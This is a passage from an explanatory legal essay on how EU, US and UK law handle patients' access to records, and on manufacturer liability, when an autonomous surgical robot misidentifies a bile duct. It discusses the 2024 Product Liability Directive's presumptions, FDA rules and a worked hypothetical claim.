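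Patients have a more certain right to a copy of their own data. Images of a patient's ducts and the scores attached to them are health data if anyone can link them to the patient. In a 2023 case about dental records, the Court of Justice held that a patient can get a first copy free without giving a reason, even when the purpose is to sue.

### Who pays for an unexplainable product

Under the EU's old product liability rules, an injured person had to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A patient with no access to the robot's software would have struggled to prove either. The European Union (2024) acknowledged this when it replaced those rules with a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which expressly treats software as a product. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member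 states to write it into national law. Unlike the AI Act's exemption for old models, coverage appears to depend on when each unit was sold, so a new robot of an old design is covered.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive helps in two ways.

A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's Product Liability Rules Adopted* treats this as one of the main changes for litigation, since many European courts have been much less willing than American ones to order disclosure. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters for evidence such as a terabyte of images.

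Secondly, the court must presume a defect in some circumstances:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after such an order.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and the claimant shows that a defect is likely.

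The last presumption can also cover the causal link, and Chambers' *Defective by Design* calls this presumption the most significant. The Directive's preamble gives innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of complexity. A claimant does not have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is too difficult. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Presuming a defect when nobody can explain an injury can move costs from patients to the manufacturer. Suppose a robot is involved in 100 injuries, each costing the patient €200,000, and a defect caused 50 of them. If nobody can explain the injuries and patients must prove the defect, they could lose every case and bear the whole €20 million. If courts instead presume a defect in 70 cases, including all 50 real ones, and the manufacturer cannot rebut the presumption, it pays €14 million. Of that, €4 million is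 for 20 injuries the defect did not cause, so a recorder that let the manufacturer prove this would be worth up to €4 million to it. The manufacturer can pass some of the cost on to hospitals through higher prices, but competitors with more explainable robots could then undercut it.

A manufacturer might try to avoid disclosure by recording nothing, since a court can order it to hand over only what it has. The Directive's preamble discourages this by treating a product without legally required logging as one that breaks a safety rule, which leads to a presumption that the product is defective. For surgical robots, this deterrent will be weak until Article 12 applies, and weaker still for old models that the article does not cover.

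The presumptions do not make the manufacturer liable for every injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer with good evidence that its robot clips fewer wrong ducts than surgeons do could argue that it met this standard, even if it cannot explain this clip. The patient could then lose a claim for compensation without learning why the robot clipped the wrong duct. The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries may remove that defence. The defence would be weak here, because tests on inflamed tissue could have exposed the network's weakness.

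The Directive covers manufacturers and others in the supply chain, but not a surgeon's negligence. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. National law therefore still governs claims against surgeons and hospitals.

### The United States

US federal law encourages explanation by exempting some explainable software from regulation as a medical device. Software that supports a clinician's decision is exempt if it meets four conditions in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. It must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with medical information, and must give recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

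The FDA's guidance on these conditions, revised in January 2026, recommends describing the program's method, data and validation in plain language, and pointing out any missing patient information. The FDA is wary of software for urgent decisions because a clinician may have no time to review anything.

Under these rules, an opaque program loses the exemption and the FDA can regulate it as a device, but opacity does not make it illegal. The gallbladder robot could never qualify for the exemption, since it analyses images and acts on them itself. An app that sends prescriptions with no clinician to review the basis for them could not qualify either.

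In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI medical devices should submit to the agency and tell users. It recommends that they describe a model's inputs, outputs, known limitations and performance in different groups of patients, along with their plans to monitor it after sale. FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, even in its final form, but the agency's rules on reporting injuries are binding. If a device may have caused a serious injury, the hospital must report it to the manufacturer within ten working days, and the manufacturer must generally report it to the FDA within 30 days. Patients can search the published reports, but these are often too brief to explain what happened.

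Liability depends mainly on whose conduct the patient blames. In a malpractice claim, the patient has to prove, usually with an expert witness, that the surgeon or hospital fell below the professional standard and that this caused the injury. A surgeon who ignored a clear warning on the monitor would face this kind of claim. A product claim concerns the robot's design, manufacture or warnings, and state law sets the details. A manufacturer would face a product claim if it knew that its network confused ducts in inflamed tissue and did not disclose this.

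Manufacturers can usually meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to inform the patient. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about an injury during surgery with a da Vinci robot, the Washington Supreme Court held that the manufacturer also had to warn the hospital that bought the robot. The same duty makes sense for an autonomous robot, because the hospital chooses which patients the robot operates on.

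In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the FDA's most demanding approval process blocks most state-law claims that would add to the federal requirements. Manufacturers of devices cleared by the easier route generally do not get this protection. A level-4 surgical robot might well need the stricter approval, and the patient might then be unable to argue in court that its design was unsafe.

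American patients have strong powers to obtain evidence once they sue. Both sides must hand over relevant material on request, and courts can penalise a party that destroys electronic evidence. But US law has no general equivalent of the EU's presumption for complex products, so a patient who gets the complete log may still lose if no expert can say what was wrong with the network.

### The United Kingdom and the duty of candour

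The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI under the ordinary rules for medical devices. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. The agency published transparency principles with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2024, but they are not binding. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026.

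A British patient who sues the manufacturer must prove the defect under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, without the EU's new presumptions. The Court of Justice's ruling on automated decisions does not bind British courts, though they may take it into account.

The statutory *duty of candour*, which is not specific to AI, gives English patients one of the clearest rights to an explanation after an injury. A hospital must tell a patient about a serious safety incident as soon as reasonably practicable, give a true account of all the facts it knows, apologise, and say what further inquiries it will make. It must then report the results in writing. France has a similar rule, under which a patient harmed by treatment must be told the circumstances and causes within 15 days of discovering the harm or asking about it.

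These rules rightly put the duty on the people who treated the patient. Their weakness is that a hospital can only pass on what it knows. If the manufacturer does not share the scores, the hospital could comply by telling the patient that the robot clipped the wrong duct and that nobody at the hospital knows why.

### Applying the rules to the clipped duct

Suppose the operation takes place in an EU country in 2029, with a robot model first sold that year, and the AI Act's duties have not changed. The patient's access to records would then depend mostly on who holds them.

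| Record | Likely holder | The patient's best route |
|---|---|---|
| Operation notes, camera images, label and scores | Hospital | A data protection request, with no reason needed |
| The same data on the manufacturer's servers | Manufacturer | A request to the hospital, or to the manufacturer if it decides how to use the data |
| Film of the operating team | Hospital | A request, which the hospital may limit to protect staff |
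| Error rates in inflamed tissue | Manufacturer | A court order for disclosure |
| The software version and parameters | Manufacturer | A court order, probably for an expert bound to secrecy |

The patient may also be able to get some of the manufacturer's documents without suing. Under the EU's device law, a national authority that believes a device has caused damage must, if asked, help the injured patient get information from the manufacturer. But the authority can decline if the courts normally handle such disclosure, and it must usually protect the manufacturer's intellectual property.

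To win against the manufacturer, the patient would first have to prove the injury, which is easy to do with the scan. The log shows that the robot mistook one duct for another, but surgeons make that mistake too, so a court may not treat it as an obvious malfunction. The patient would do better to obtain the recordings of earlier operations. If they confirmed that the network mislabelled ducts far more often after a similar pull, a court could well find a defect likely. The manufacturer would then have to show that the robot was as safe as people could expect, or that something else caused the injury.

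A claim against the surgeon or the hospital is harder. In most countries the patient would have to prove that a competent surgeon would have stopped the robot within four seconds, based on a label without a score. It may be easier to show that the hospital ignored the manufacturer's instructions, for example by using the robot on tissue the instructions excluded.

Neither claim requires anyone to establish why the network gave this duct a score of 0.72. The court has to decide only whether the product was defective or someone was negligent. The manufacturer can pay to settle the case before then, possibly on condition that the patient does not disclose the evidence.
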